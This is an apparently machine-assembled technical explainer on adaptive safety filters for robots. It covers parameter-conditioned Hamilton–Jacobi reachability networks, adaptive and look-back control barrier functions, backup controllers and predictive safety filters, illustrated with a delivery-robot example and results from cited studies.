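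The filter that receives the new limit immediately overrides the northward course and steers to delay the collision as long as possible. When the engine recovers, the evader is just outside the unsafe set for its normal turning rate, and it escapes. The fixed filter still uses the old safe set, so it lets the evader continue north and intervenes only at the old boundary. By the time the engine recovers, the evader can no longer avoid the pursuer even at its full turning rate.

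The adaptive filter did better, but it had no guarantee during the failure. If the engine had stayed broken, a pursuer playing its best strategy could still have forced a collision. Each safe set in the family assumes that β will keep its present value, so none of them accounts for an engine that is about to fail. To guarantee safety through a failure at any moment, the filter would have to use the set for β = 2.5 from the start. Similarly, if somebody might mop the floor at any time, the delivery robot must always keep 2.0 metres clear at 2 m/s, the same distance a fixed worst-case bound would require. Selecting a set during operation safely reduces caution only if the change is gradual or the robot gets some warning.

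In another simulation, the aim was to reach a set of states instead of avoiding one. A rocket with six state variables had to land on an offshore pad that currents could push up to two rocket lengths to either side. The parameter was the pad's horizontal position. The rocket landed when its controller kept reading this position and adjusted the sideways thrust, but missed the pad when the controller used the original position. Including this parameter, the problem has seven variables, more than grid solvers can usually handle. Borquez and colleagues also trained a network for three vehicles with nine state variables and three adjustable collision distances.

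### Confidence in a model of human behaviour

A parameter can also represent how far a robot should trust a prediction. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied this to a self-driving car that has to predict what a human driver nearby will do. They used Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts the driver's steering and acceleration as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Their software widens this distribution when the driver behaves unexpectedly:

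driver's action ~ N(μ, Σ/β), with β between 0.03 and 1

At β = 1 the car relies fully on the prediction. At β = 0.03 the prediction's standard deviation is almost six times larger. After every observed action, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of these two values, and β is set to their average, weighted by those probabilities. If both start at 50 per cent and the driver's action is three standard deviations from the prediction, measured at β = 1, the probability of β = 1 drops to about 7 per cent.

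The software then cuts the distribution down to a range of possible actions and computes every state the other car could reach in the next three seconds. Those positions, plus a margin of 1.5 metres, become the region to avoid. Nakamura and Bansal treated the limits of the range as parameters, which made the problem 14-dimensional, and trained one network for all the ranges. Querying the network took 0.0037 seconds on average.

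They tested the method on two scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded traffic. In one, a driver starts a U-turn from the right-hand lane while the self-driving car approaches at 21 m/s. With the confidence parameter, the car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked gently to a halt. Without it, the car detected the danger at 10 metres, braked as hard as it could and crashed. In the other scene, a driver runs a stop sign, and the car detected the danger at 48 metres with the parameter and 6 metres without it.

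Nakamura and Bansal hand-picked these two scenes and manually tuned the lowest value of β until the car behaved safely in both. The range of actions contains only 7.5 per cent of the distribution for each control input, and even the wider range at the lowest confidence covers only about 41 per cent of the original prediction. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than one against every action the driver could physically take.

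### Sensor readings as the condition

A few numbers cannot describe a cluttered room, so later researchers gave the network sensor readings directly. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) built a filter for a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Its network takes a lidar scan, the robot's position and heading, and the current disturbance bound. They trained it on solutions computed on a grid for 1,000 random scenes, and using a grid limited them to a model of the robot with three state variables.

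The robot estimates the disturbance by comparing its actual motion over two seconds with the motion its model predicted. It collects these estimates over a further two seconds, drops the most extreme fifth, and sets the bound at the mean plus two standard deviations. The filter intervenes when V falls to 0.49 metres instead of zero, to allow for errors in the network. On validation data, the network overestimated V by more than 0.49 metres in at most 1 per cent of cases.

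Lin and colleagues ran the robot through an obstacle course with five controllers, ten times each, and then repeated the trials with an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle. On the normal floor, their filter reduced collisions from 31 to 1 in 50 runs. On the oily floor, it reduced them from 48 to 9. With one of the controllers on the oily floor, the robot crashed in eight of ten runs using another learned filter, which does not estimate disturbances, and in one of ten using theirs.

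In simulations with a planner that ignored obstacles, the robot collided in 8 per cent of runs with the full filter, 55 per cent without the 0.49-metre margin and 79 per cent without the disturbance estimate. With no filter, it collided in 80 per cent.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* describes a faster variant, in which a large network takes a map of the surroundings as input and outputs the weights of a small network. The filter can query the small network 200 times a second. With the filter, a wheeled delivery robot avoided static obstacles in all ten hardware trials, compared with seven when it used the best planner without a filter.

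Every new map replaces the safe set. According to the dissertation, doing this safely requires a sensor range greater than the distance at which a new obstacle becomes unavoidable plus the distance the robot travels between maps. The simulated robot, which drives at a constant 1 m/s, needs about 2 metres to turn away from a flat wall. Its sensors reach 3 metres ahead and it moves 5 centimetres between maps, so it has almost a metre to spare. The condition assumes that nothing moves and that new obstacles appear only at the edge of the sensors' view, and both assumptions fail when a person steps out from behind a shelf.

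### A family tested on a full-size car

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (October 2026), Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues combined sensor readings and physical parameters in one network for a car with eight state variables. The network receives the track edges over the next 254 metres, the friction between tyres and road, and a scale for the disturbance. The safety filter has to keep the car between the edges.

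In simulation, the car stayed on 11 tracks not used in training, at every tested friction value from 0.4 to 2.0, as long as the network received the correct value. A filter trained only for a friction of 0.92 let the car leave the track in every trial at 0.4 and 0.6, and in about half of them at 1.6 and 2.0. With the network that covered the whole range, the car was at most 0.45 m/s slower than with one trained for the exact friction.

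In a real-world test, a professional driver tried to steer a full-size electric car out of a marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time and kept the car inside in every session, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s and accelerations of about 1 g. The result covers only the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the line without counting as a failure. The specification also excludes rollover and tyre wear.

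### Selecting the wrong set

Sahin and colleagues also gave the network wrong friction values on purpose. The table shows how often the simulated car left the track when the true friction was 0.92.

| Assumed friction | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 to 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that left the track | about 90% | 40% | 0% | 43% | about 90% |

Underestimating the grip was about as dangerous here as overestimating it. The result of Fisac and colleagues on tighter disturbance bounds does not help in this case. A large disturbance bound contains the smaller ones, but a model of a car on a slippery road does not include the behaviour of the same car on a grippy one. A steering command that is right on the slippery road can take the car off the track on the grippy one. On a more slippery road, overestimating the grip was the more dangerous error. With a true friction of 0.72, assuming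 0.92 led to failures in 73 per cent of trials, while assuming 0.52 led to failures in 17 per cent.

The hardware trials provide little evidence about this risk. The researchers chose the friction values themselves, between 0.80 and 1.00, on dry ground where the true value was 0.92. The car stayed in the corridor each time, but the simulated failures begin just outside that range of friction values.

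A filter can allow for some uncertainty by evaluating V for several parameter values and using the lowest result. When Sahin and colleagues did this over a band of 10 per cent either side of the assumed friction, the car never left the track, and its average speed on the unseen tracks fell from 13.07 to 12.66 m/s. This approach still requires knowing how wide the band should be. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) derives this kind of uncertainty from data for parameters, such as mass or thrust, that enter the equations linearly. The method infers a probability distribution for them from a few short trajectories and computes a safe set from a bound that holds with a chosen probability. The examples include a lunar lander with six state variables.

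The estimated disturbance bound also takes time to reflect a change. Lin and colleagues name this delay as one cause of the remaining collisions in their tests, along with disturbances larger than the estimate.

The true value may lie outside the trained range. Suppose engineers trained the delivery robot's network for D between 0 and 2, and the mopped floor requires 3. The network's output at 3 could be anything. If the software uses 2 instead, the robot starts braking 1.0 metre from the wall and hits it at about 1.4 m/s. Sensor readings can fall outside the range too. Lin and colleagues had trained with scattered round obstacles and no walls. To get their robot through narrow corridors, where it had the least room for error, they had to give up part of the protection by discarding all lidar readings outside a 90-degree cone in front and removing the 0.49-metre margin.

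### Errors in the network

Even with the correct parameter, the network only approximates V, and it must do so for a whole family of problems at once. To measure the consequences, Jang and Xiao (November 2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, retrained six earlier methods on a simple car model with three state variables, for which a grid solver gives the true safe set, and tested them in nine kinds of obstacle layout.

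All six labelled some unsafe states as safe. The parameter-conditioned network made no such errors with one obstacle but made some in every layout with several. The networks from Lin and colleagues and from the dissertation made them in every scene. When the car started from states labelled safe and followed the network's safety actions, it crashed in up to 1.1 per cent of runs with Lin and colleagues' network and up to 2.7 per cent with the dissertation's. The dissertation's network subtracts a non-negative correction from the distance to the nearest obstacle, so it cannot label the inside of an observed obstacle as safe. But it can still make the error that matters for a filter, which is to label as safe a state from which the car cannot avoid the obstacle.

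Jang and Xiao traced part of the problem to the training method. They proved that, without disturbances, a function that satisfies the variational inequality almost everywhere can lie above the true V but never below it. The inequality fails only at creases, where the function has no well-defined slope and random samples almost never land. Training that only reduces the residual can therefore produce a safe set that is too large.

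Their own network W aims to satisfy two conditions instead:

- W never exceeds the present margin l.
- Wherever W is at least zero, some action keeps it from falling.

If both conditions hold, every state with W ≥ 0 is safe, because the robot can keep W from becoming negative and l is at least as large as W. The network's structure enforces the first condition, apart from a small smoothing error. Training enlarges the set where W ≥ 0 and penalises violations of the second condition. A search program looks for the worst violations and adds them to the training data.

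In the nine layouts, this network labelled no unsafe state as safe, caused no collisions, and recognised between 97 and 99.9 per cent of the safe states. It failed in some more crowded scenes, where it has to merge neighbouring obstacles because it can accept only six at a time. With a ten-variable quadrotor among dense obstacles, it recognised only 79 per cent of the safe states, but 0.16 per cent of its flights crashed, compared with 0.60 per cent for the parameter-conditioned network. Jang and Xiao do not claim a guarantee, because training reduces violations of the second condition but does not rule them out. Their model also includes no disturbance.

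### What the family still fixes

With a family of safe sets, a robot can use data from operation to update any input that engineers have made a parameter, including the control limits and the position of obstacles, both of which the Gaussian-process method left fixed. The update takes milliseconds and works for models too large for a grid. Engineers still fix in advance the list of parameters, the range of each and the equations through which they act.

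If the only parameter is a single D for the whole floor, no member of the family describes a dry floor with a wet strip. With D = 3, the robot starts braking at about twice the necessary distance, and with D = 1.5 it crashes. Engineers could add the strip's position and width as parameters, but they would have to anticipate wet strips, and the robot would have to detect the strip before reaching it. Each added parameter also gives the network more cases to approximate.

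The choice of family also determines which harms the filter can account for. In these examples, the failure set can move, grow or shrink, but it always covers only collisions or leaving a track, so none of the safe sets in the family would keep the delivery robot from spilling its soup.

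## Adjusting a barrier constraint from recent measurements

Engineers using a control barrier function can keep the function h and update only the dynamics model inside the constraint. This update requires no new safe set and very little computing time.

For the delivery robot, let h be the old safety value function p − v²/5, computed for D = 1.5. Let b be the braking command, which cannot exceed 4 m/s², and d the present disturbance, so that the robot slows at b − d. With α(h) = kh, the barrier constraint is

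−v + (2v/5)(b − d) ≥ −kh

which, solved for the braking, becomes

b ≥ d + 2.5 (1 − kh/v)

At the boundary, where h = 0, the robot must brake at d + 2.5 m/s². For d = 1.5, this is full braking. If measurements show that d is only 0.3, then 2.8 m/s² is enough and the robot stops more gently. The boundary does not move, so the robot still has to keep the same distance from the wall. If d is 3, the constraint requires 5.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver.

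### Adaptive control barrier functions

Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, combined barrier functions with adaptive control, a branch of control theory that adjusts a model while the machine runs. They write the dynamics as

ẋ = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u

where θ is a list of unknown constants, such as friction coefficients, and F(x) describes how they affect the motion. The filter uses an estimate θ̂ in their place. If h does not itself depend on θ, the constraint and the rule for updating the estimate are

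∂h/∂x · (f(x) + F(x)θ̂ + g(x)u) ≥ 0

dθ̂/dt = −Γ (∂h/∂x · F(x))ᵀ

The matrix Γ sets how fast the estimate changes. To prove safety, Taylor and Ames subtract a penalty for the estimation error from h:

H = h − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Γ⁻¹ (θ − θ̂)

The error θ − θ̂ adds an unknown term to the rate of change of h. The update rule makes the penalty contribute an equal and opposite term, so the two cancel and H never decreases. If H starts at or above zero, h therefore stays at or above zero. Starting there requires every eigenvalue of Γ to be at least c²/(2h₀), where c is the largest possible initial error and h₀ is the initial value of h. A robot that starts near the boundary with a poor estimate therefore has to adapt quickly.

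The update rule uses only the current state and never compares a prediction with a measurement. It always moves the estimate in the direction that makes the constraint stricter. The delivery robot's estimated disturbance rises whenever the robot is moving, on any floor. The guarantee holds even if the estimate does not approach the true value, and Taylor and Ames point out that the estimate need not even stay bounded.

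The method was tested on a simulated car that had to stay at least 1.8 metres behind the car in front for every metre per second of its own speed. The initial friction estimates were ten times too high, so the model overestimated how much friction would slow the car. The adaptive filter kept the required distance, but a comparison controller with a fixed model did not.

The drawback is that h may never fall, because the right-hand side of the constraint is zero. A delivery robot moving at 2 m/s, 10 metres from the wall, has a margin of 9.2 metres, so it would have to brake at once and stop 9.2 metres from the wall. Taylor and Ames show that engineers cannot just restore the usual −α(h). In their counterexample, a system has to stay between −1 and 1, but with the relaxed constraint it settles into an oscillation that repeatedly leaves this range. They instead made h constant away from the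 boundary, so that the constraint has an effect only close to it. Lopez, Slotine and How (2020) demonstrated in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* that this can make the commands switch back and forth at high frequency.

### Narrowing the range of possible models

Lopez and colleagues let h fall again but hold back a reserve. If ϑ is the largest possible estimation error, the constraint becomes

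∂h/∂x · (f(x) + F(x)θ̂ + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h − ½ ϑᵀ Γ⁻¹ ϑ)

The robot may now approach the boundary until h equals the reserve, ½ ϑᵀ Γ⁻¹ ϑ. Faster adaptation would make the reserve smaller, but it has well-known side effects in practice, so Lopez and colleagues reduce ϑ with data. Their method, set-membership estimation, starts from a set of possible parameter values. After each batch of measurements, it discards the values that cannot explain them to within a fixed error:

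new set = old set ∩ values consistent with the latest measurements

A simulated aircraft with two unknown aerodynamic coefficients pulled up into a half loop without exceeding its pitch rate limit. The measurements narrowed the ranges of the coefficients by 63.0 and 90.5 per cent, and the aircraft reached 97.9 per cent of the permitted pitch rate. Without the narrowing, the filter kept the pitch rate further below the limit. In a second manoeuvre, the first range shrank by only 16.5 per cent, because the motion revealed less about that coefficient.

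Lopez and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe while the set changes, provided that the largest possible error only decreases. This works if all the measurements come from one fixed value of θ. Suppose the delivery robot can measure d to within 0.1. On the dry floor it measures 0.3, which leaves the range from 0.2 to 0.4. After someone mops the floor, it measures 3, which allows only values from 2.9 to 3.1. The two ranges do not overlap, so no value remains for the constraint to use.

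In that case the software can at least detect that something is wrong, but a smaller change can go unnoticed. If dust on the floor raises d to 0.45, a measurement of 0.45 is consistent with values from 0.35 to 0.55. The overlap with the old range, 0.35 to 0.40, becomes the new range. It is narrower than the old range and does not contain the true value.

Later methods kept the rule of intersecting sets, including those in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) and *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025). The 2022 paper also covers uncertainty about the effect of the robot's actions. In *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, Kamaldar (2026) calls constant parameters a standard assumption in adaptive control and leaves slowly changing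 ones to future work. The assumption is reasonable for the mass of a load that a robot arm carries throughout a task, but not for the friction of a floor that someone may mop. Some recent methods allow parameters to vary, in one case with a known limit on the variation.

How quickly the estimate settles also matters. Kamaldar warns that a temporary estimation error near the boundary can cause a violation. In Kamaldar's method, the barrier function influences the learning more strongly as the robot approaches the boundary.

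### Looking back over a short window

One solution is to forget old measurements. *LBA-CBF* (look-back adaptive control barrier functions; AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a bank of ready-made models instead of a single estimate.

1. Before deployment, build a bank of candidate models, for example one for every combination of wind and payload on a grid.
2. At each control step, use every model to predict the current state from the previous state and action, and record the squared error.
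3. For each model j, add up the errors of the last W steps to get a total E_j.
4. Retain every model whose total satisfies E_j ≤ E_min + η, where E_min is the lowest total in the bank and η is a chosen tolerance.
5. Apply the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the barrier constraint of every retained model.

The delivery robot updates a total by adding the newest error and subtracting the one that has just left the window. Once the robot has spent W steps on the wet floor, its measurements from the dry floor no longer count. The unknown parameters can also enter the model in any way, whereas the adaptive methods above need them to enter linearly.

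With η = 0, the filter uses only the best-fitting model, and with a very large η it guards against every model in the bank, like a fixed worst-case filter. Intermediate values are useful because several models often fit a short record about equally well. For example, if a robot has been coasting, its recent measurements contain no information about its brakes, so noise may determine whether a model with good or bad brakes fits best.

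The safety argument is short. Let C_j(u) be the rate at which h changes under model j when the robot takes action u, plus α(h). The barrier constraint for that model is then C_j(u) ≥ 0. Suppose the retained set contains a model s that is at least as pessimistic as reality, meaning that C_s(u) ≤ C_true(u) for every available action. If the filter finds an action u* that satisfies all the constraints, then

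C_true(u*) ≥ C_s(u*) ≥ 0

and the action also satisfies the constraint for the real dynamics. The true model does not need to be in the bank. If the real disturbance is 2.8, a retained model with d = 3 is enough.

For the robot to stay safe permanently, the bank must contain a suitable model at every step, the tolerance η must be large enough to retain that model, and some action must satisfy all the constraints. When an action affects h only after several steps, as with a position limit on a robot that controls its acceleration, the change in dynamics must also not violate any intermediate constraint by itself. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a sufficient η exists whenever the bank contains a suitable model, but the robot cannot calculate it, so they chose η by experiment. The choice matters most just after the dynamics change, when old data still fill most of the window and may favour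 a model that is now too optimistic.

### Tests with wind, payloads and tyres

AL-Sunni and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that had to descend through five gates, each a 0.84-metre gap between two obstacles. The sideways wind reversed three times without warning, and an unknown payload made the drone 30 per cent heavier. The unfiltered controller steered straight for the goal, so the filter alone had to avoid the obstacles. The bank held 11,341 models, and the window covered five steps, or 0.1 seconds. The table shows the results for 26 random starting positions.

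| Filter | No collision | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters supplied | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Look-back, each of three values of η | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| L1 adaptive | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Fixed worst-case bounds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model without wind or payload | 46% | 0% | 0% |

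The robust adaptive filter comes from *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2022), which extends the method of Lopez and colleagues to constraints that the action affects only indirectly. This filter steered the drone far around the obstacles and intervened about nine times as much as the look-back filter. The filter with fixed worst-case bounds avoided collisions only because the drone left the arena within 0.35 seconds and never came back.

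In further simulations with shifted gates, raising the tolerance η from 0 to 0.05 increased the drone's median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres.

The comparison favours the look-back filter because its bank included the payload, while the three adaptive alternatives treated everything unknown as an added force and did not identify how the payload weakened the rotors' effect. The alternatives' collisions followed a common pattern in which no action near an obstacle satisfied all the constraints, so the software applied the unfiltered command. A better emergency action might have prevented some of these crashes.

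In tests on a real Crazyflie, a small research quadrotor, the bank held 250,000 models, one for each point on a 500 by 500 grid of possible horizontal forces. The filter ran at 50 Hz with a window of three steps and η = 0, so it used only the best-fitting model. In one test, the drone hovered beside an obstacle while a fan pushed it towards the obstacle. It crashed after about 8 seconds with a fixed model, but with the look-back filter it hovered for more than twice as long without a violation. When the drone flew past the obstacle to a goal, it crossed the safety boundary in six of eight flights with the fixed-model filter and in none with the look-back filter.

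The researchers then hung a weight from the drone on a rope. The swinging weight exerted a constantly changing force, and the look-back filter kept the drone safe. They also cut the rope in flight to test an abrupt change, and the filter adapted. They could not repeat the rope-cutting test with the fixed model because the drone had already violated the limit with the weight attached.

In tests of tyre friction, a small F1TENTH race car used the best of 10,000 models in a controller that planned ahead under barrier constraints. It completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones, but crashed on both when it used a fixed model. The researchers changed the tyres between runs, so the tests do not show what happens when grip changes in the middle of a bend.

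### Learning the model from simulation and a little real data

A bank needs equations that describe the robot reasonably well for some choice of parameters. SafeDPA, introduced in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2023), replaces these equations with neural networks and filters a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

In simulation, one network learns to predict the next state from the current state, the action and a short numerical code z that summarises conditions such as drag. The policy receives the same code. Since a real robot cannot observe these conditions directly, another network learns to estimate z from the most recent states and actions. The researchers then fine-tune the prediction and estimation networks on a small amount of real data. During operation, the estimate of z changes with the robot's recent motion, and the filter chooses the action closest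 to the policy's proposal that satisfies

h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − c) h(x) + ε

where c is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how fast h may fall, and ε is a margin for prediction errors.

The physical test used a one-tenth-scale car that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle in the middle. The simulated training set contained 20 million state-action pairs, and the real one contained about 20,000, or 0.1 per cent as many. The real data came from driving the car in circles on open floor with nothing attached. The car then had to tow objects that had appeared in neither data set. The table shows the safety rates, including those for rapid motor adaptation, a method that also estimates conditions from recent motion but was trained to avoid collisions by a penalty and has no filter.

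| Car towing | SafeDPA | SafeDPA without real data | Rapid motor adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 34% | 25% |
| A cardboard box | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| A chair | 100% | 45% | 25% |

Fine-tuning made the predictions on real trajectories about ten times as accurate, and without it the filter was much less effective. Even with fine-tuning, the car was unsafe in a quarter of the tests with nothing attached, the condition closest to the real training data. Xiao and colleagues prove that the car stays in the safe set if ε exceeds the combined effect of all the prediction errors. They add that finding exact bounds on these errors is a hard problem in machine learning, so in practice engineers have to estimate ε from data. Fine-tuning also happens before deployment, so if conditions change in a way that the code z cannot represent, the car cannot adapt until it is retrained.

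### When no action satisfies the constraint

All these methods can fail even with a perfect model, because h may no longer describe a control invariant set. On the mopped floor, the delivery robot needs 2.0 metres to stop from 2 m/s. Suppose the filter has correctly identified d = 3 but still uses the old h, with k = 2 per second. At that speed, full braking satisfies the constraint if the robot is at least 1.4 metres from the wall, and no action satisfies it any closer. Between 2.0 and 1.4 metres, the filter therefore still finds an action that satisfies the constraint, although a collision is already unavoidable.

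Engineers might respond by relaxing the constraint. With k doubled to 4, the solution disappears at 1.1 metres instead of 1.4, but the robot still hits the wall. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) gives a similar example in which raising the gain from 4 to 8 restored a solution only temporarily. Even maximum braking from the start was not enough there, because the supposed safe set contained irrecoverable states. The paper calls this intrinsic infeasibility and advises checking for it before adjusting h or α. The remedy is a different safe set, such as one repaired with the reachability updates described earlier.

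The constraint can also have no solution even when the robot could still stop. On a dry floor where the real disturbance is 0.3, a retained model with d = 3 requires more braking at the old boundary than the brakes can supply, although full braking would stop the robot in time. Kamaldar describes the same effect for wide worst-case bounds. A larger tolerance in the look-back method therefore protects better against choosing the wrong model, but makes it more likely that no action satisfies every constraint.

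In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) address both problems with a backup controller, a simple manoeuvre that can keep the robot inside a small safe region for every parameter value in a known range. At each step, the software uses the current parameter estimates to predict where this manoeuvre would take the robot, and leaves a margin for estimation errors. The filter then allows only actions after which the manoeuvre would still avoid failure and end in the small region.

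Daş and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that was about 59 per cent heavier than its model assumed. A version without adaptation intervened too late and let the drone drop below its minimum height, while the adaptive version kept it safe. They acknowledge that their optimisation can still have no solution, in which case the filter switches to the backup controller. This helps only if the robot can still complete the manoeuvre. The method also assumes that the unknown parameters stay constant, and its error bounds only shrink, so a drone that picked up a heavy load mid-flight could have too small a safety margin.

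## Checking safety by planning ahead at every step

Daş and colleagues' filter predicts at every step where one prepared backup manoeuvre would take the robot. A predictive safety filter instead searches for a new escape plan at every step, so it doesn't need a stored table of all safe states. It allows an action if it can find a plan that starts with that action and ends in a state where the engineers already know how to keep the robot safe. For the delivery robot, such a plan might be to drive on for a tenth of a second and then brake to a stop.

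Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced the method for robots with linear dynamics in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018). They extended it to nonlinear dynamics and learned models in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018).

### The planning problem

The filter uses a model f that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each control step it solves this problem:

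minimise ‖u_policy − u₀‖ over the actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}, subject to

- x₀ = the robot's current state
- x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i) for every step i of the plan
- every x_i is outside the failure set and every u_i is in U
- x_N is in the terminal set

The number of steps N is the planning horizon. The terminal set contains states from which a known controller can avoid failure forever. The robot carries out only the first action, u₀, then measures its new state and solves the problem again. If a valid plan can begin with the policy's own action, the minimum is zero and the filter leaves that action unchanged.

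The states for which this problem has a solution form a safe set, although nobody computes it. The terminal set can be much smaller and simpler than this safe set. For the delivery robot, it can be the states in which the robot is standing still and not touching the wall.

The horizon has to be long enough for the robot to reach the terminal set. With D = 1.5, the robot slows at 2.5 m/s², so stopping from 2 m/s takes 0.8 seconds, or eight 0.1-second steps. With a five-step horizon, no plan could bring the robot to a stop from a speed above 1.25 m/s, even if the wall were 50 metres away. Designers can lengthen the horizon, which takes more computing, or enlarge the terminal set, for example by including slow driving with enough room to stop.

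### Why the next problem also has a solution

A filter is useless if it can find a plan at one step but not at the next. Recursive feasibility is the guarantee that this cannot happen, and its proof is short when the model is exact.

Suppose the filter has found the plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}. The robot carries out u₀ and arrives at x₁, as predicted. The remaining actions u₁, …, u_{N−1} still avoid failure and end in the terminal set, so they solve the next problem with a horizon one step shorter. If the terminal controller keeps the robot inside the terminal set, adding its action at the end restores the full length. For the delivery robot, "coast for one step, then brake for eight" becomes "brake for eight, then stand still for one". The same argument applies at every step, so if the first problem has a solution, every later one does too.

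Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow terminal sets that the robot may leave, as long as the terminal controller still avoids failure. The full-length problem may then have no solution. If so, the filter shortens the horizon one step at a time and switches to the terminal controller when no steps remain.

Real robots do not follow the model exactly, so the plan needs some slack. The filter plans with the best available model but tightens every limit at step i of the plan by a fraction

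ε_i = ε (1 − ρ^{i/2}) / (1 − ρ^{1/2})

Here ε is the allowance for the first step, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback can remove a deviation from the plan. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits at the end of a 20-step plan are about 38 per cent tighter. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for every ε, the filter keeps the robot safe if the model error is below some threshold. This guarantee is as likely to hold as the error bound is to hold at all times.

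### Simulating a backup policy

Model predictive shielding replaces the search with a simulation of one fixed backup policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) uses the following procedure at each step:

1. Simulate the learned policy's action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for a fixed number of steps.
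3. If the simulated robot avoids failure and reaches a set of states where the backup policy is safe forever, carry out the learned policy's action.
4. Otherwise carry out the backup policy's action.

A state that passes this test is called recoverable. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a safety proof similar to the one for planning. The robot starts in a recoverable state, the shield permits only actions that lead to another recoverable state, and the backup policy keeps the robot in recoverable states. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) splits the backup into a recovery policy that brings the robot to an equilibrium and a second policy that holds it there. The simulation-based filter of Oh and colleagues, which allowed no violations, also worked this way, with an emergency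 stop as the backup.

A single simulation is simpler than an optimisation, but it considers only one escape manoeuvre. If the delivery robot could swerve around a pillar, a planning filter could let it come closer than 0.80 metres at 2 m/s, while a shield whose backup policy only brakes could not. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) identify this caution in *Shield-Loco* as the main limitation of shielding, since the usual recovery policies are safe but ignore the task.

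If the model is learned, the simulation has to include its uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) therefore accepts states from which the backup policy recovers with high probability, but the check takes up most of the training time when it runs at every step. Random noise also limits the guarantees any such filter can provide. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) guarantees safety only for a finite number of steps, because unbounded noise will in general eventually push a robot out of any bounded safe set.

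### Putting new data into the plan

The model, the control limits, the error allowance and the failure set are all part of the planning problem, so the software can replace any of them before the next step. If the delivery robot learns that the disturbance is at most 0.3, its next plan can use 3.7 m/s² of braking. The filter can then let it drive at 2 m/s until it is 0.54 metres from the wall, without the grid sweeps that a stored function would need.

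Planning also solves the problem of the wet strip in front of the wall. Once the model includes the strip, every plan that crosses it accounts for weak braking there, so the filter starts braking on the dry floor, 0.98 metres from the wall. Stopping this way takes about 1.3 seconds, or 13 steps. With a horizon of eight steps, the robot would have to stop before the strip, so it would start braking 1.10 metres from the wall. The shorter horizon makes the filter more cautious but no less safe.

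Wabersich and Zeilinger tested a learned model on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The software started with only a little data from around the lowest position. The terminal set was a region near the bottom where the pendulum is safe with no torque. Another constraint limited plans to states and actions where the model's predictions were sufficiently certain. After each attempt, the software refitted the model to the new data. The pendulum reached the top after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the limits.

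The certainty constraint matters because a planner accepts any plan that looks safe in the model. If the model wrongly predicts an easy escape through unfamiliar states, the planner may well choose it. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, call this model exploitation. They train several neural networks to predict the robot's motion, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of missing data. At every state in the plan, the quantity

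noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks)

averaged over the state variables, must exceed a threshold. It is close to 1 where the networks agree and close to 0 where they do not.

In simulations of a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a drone with 12 state variables, this filter led to fewer violations than an earlier neural filter that lacked the constraint. The improvement was clearer for the cart and the drone than for the pendulum. Rewards were similar to those of unfiltered learning. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that the simplifications they made for these tests break the method's formal guarantees.

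### When a model update leaves no plan

The proof of recursive feasibility reuses the rest of the old plan, which works only if the old plan is still valid under the new model. Suppose the delivery robot is 0.90 metres from the wall at 2 m/s when its estimate of D rises from 1.5 to 2. Under the new estimate it needs 1.0 metre to stop, so the planning problem no longer has a solution.

The software can fall back on the last valid plan, which is to brake fully. If noisy measurements made the new estimate wrong and D is still 1.5, the robot stops 10 centimetres from the wall. If the new estimate is right, the robot hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

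Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, avoid this problem by restricting how the model may change. Their plans must work for every parameter value in a set that contains the true one. They narrow this set by set-membership estimation, as Lopez and colleagues do, so each new set lies inside the previous one. A plan that works for every value in the old set therefore also works for the new set, and the region in which a plan exists can only grow.

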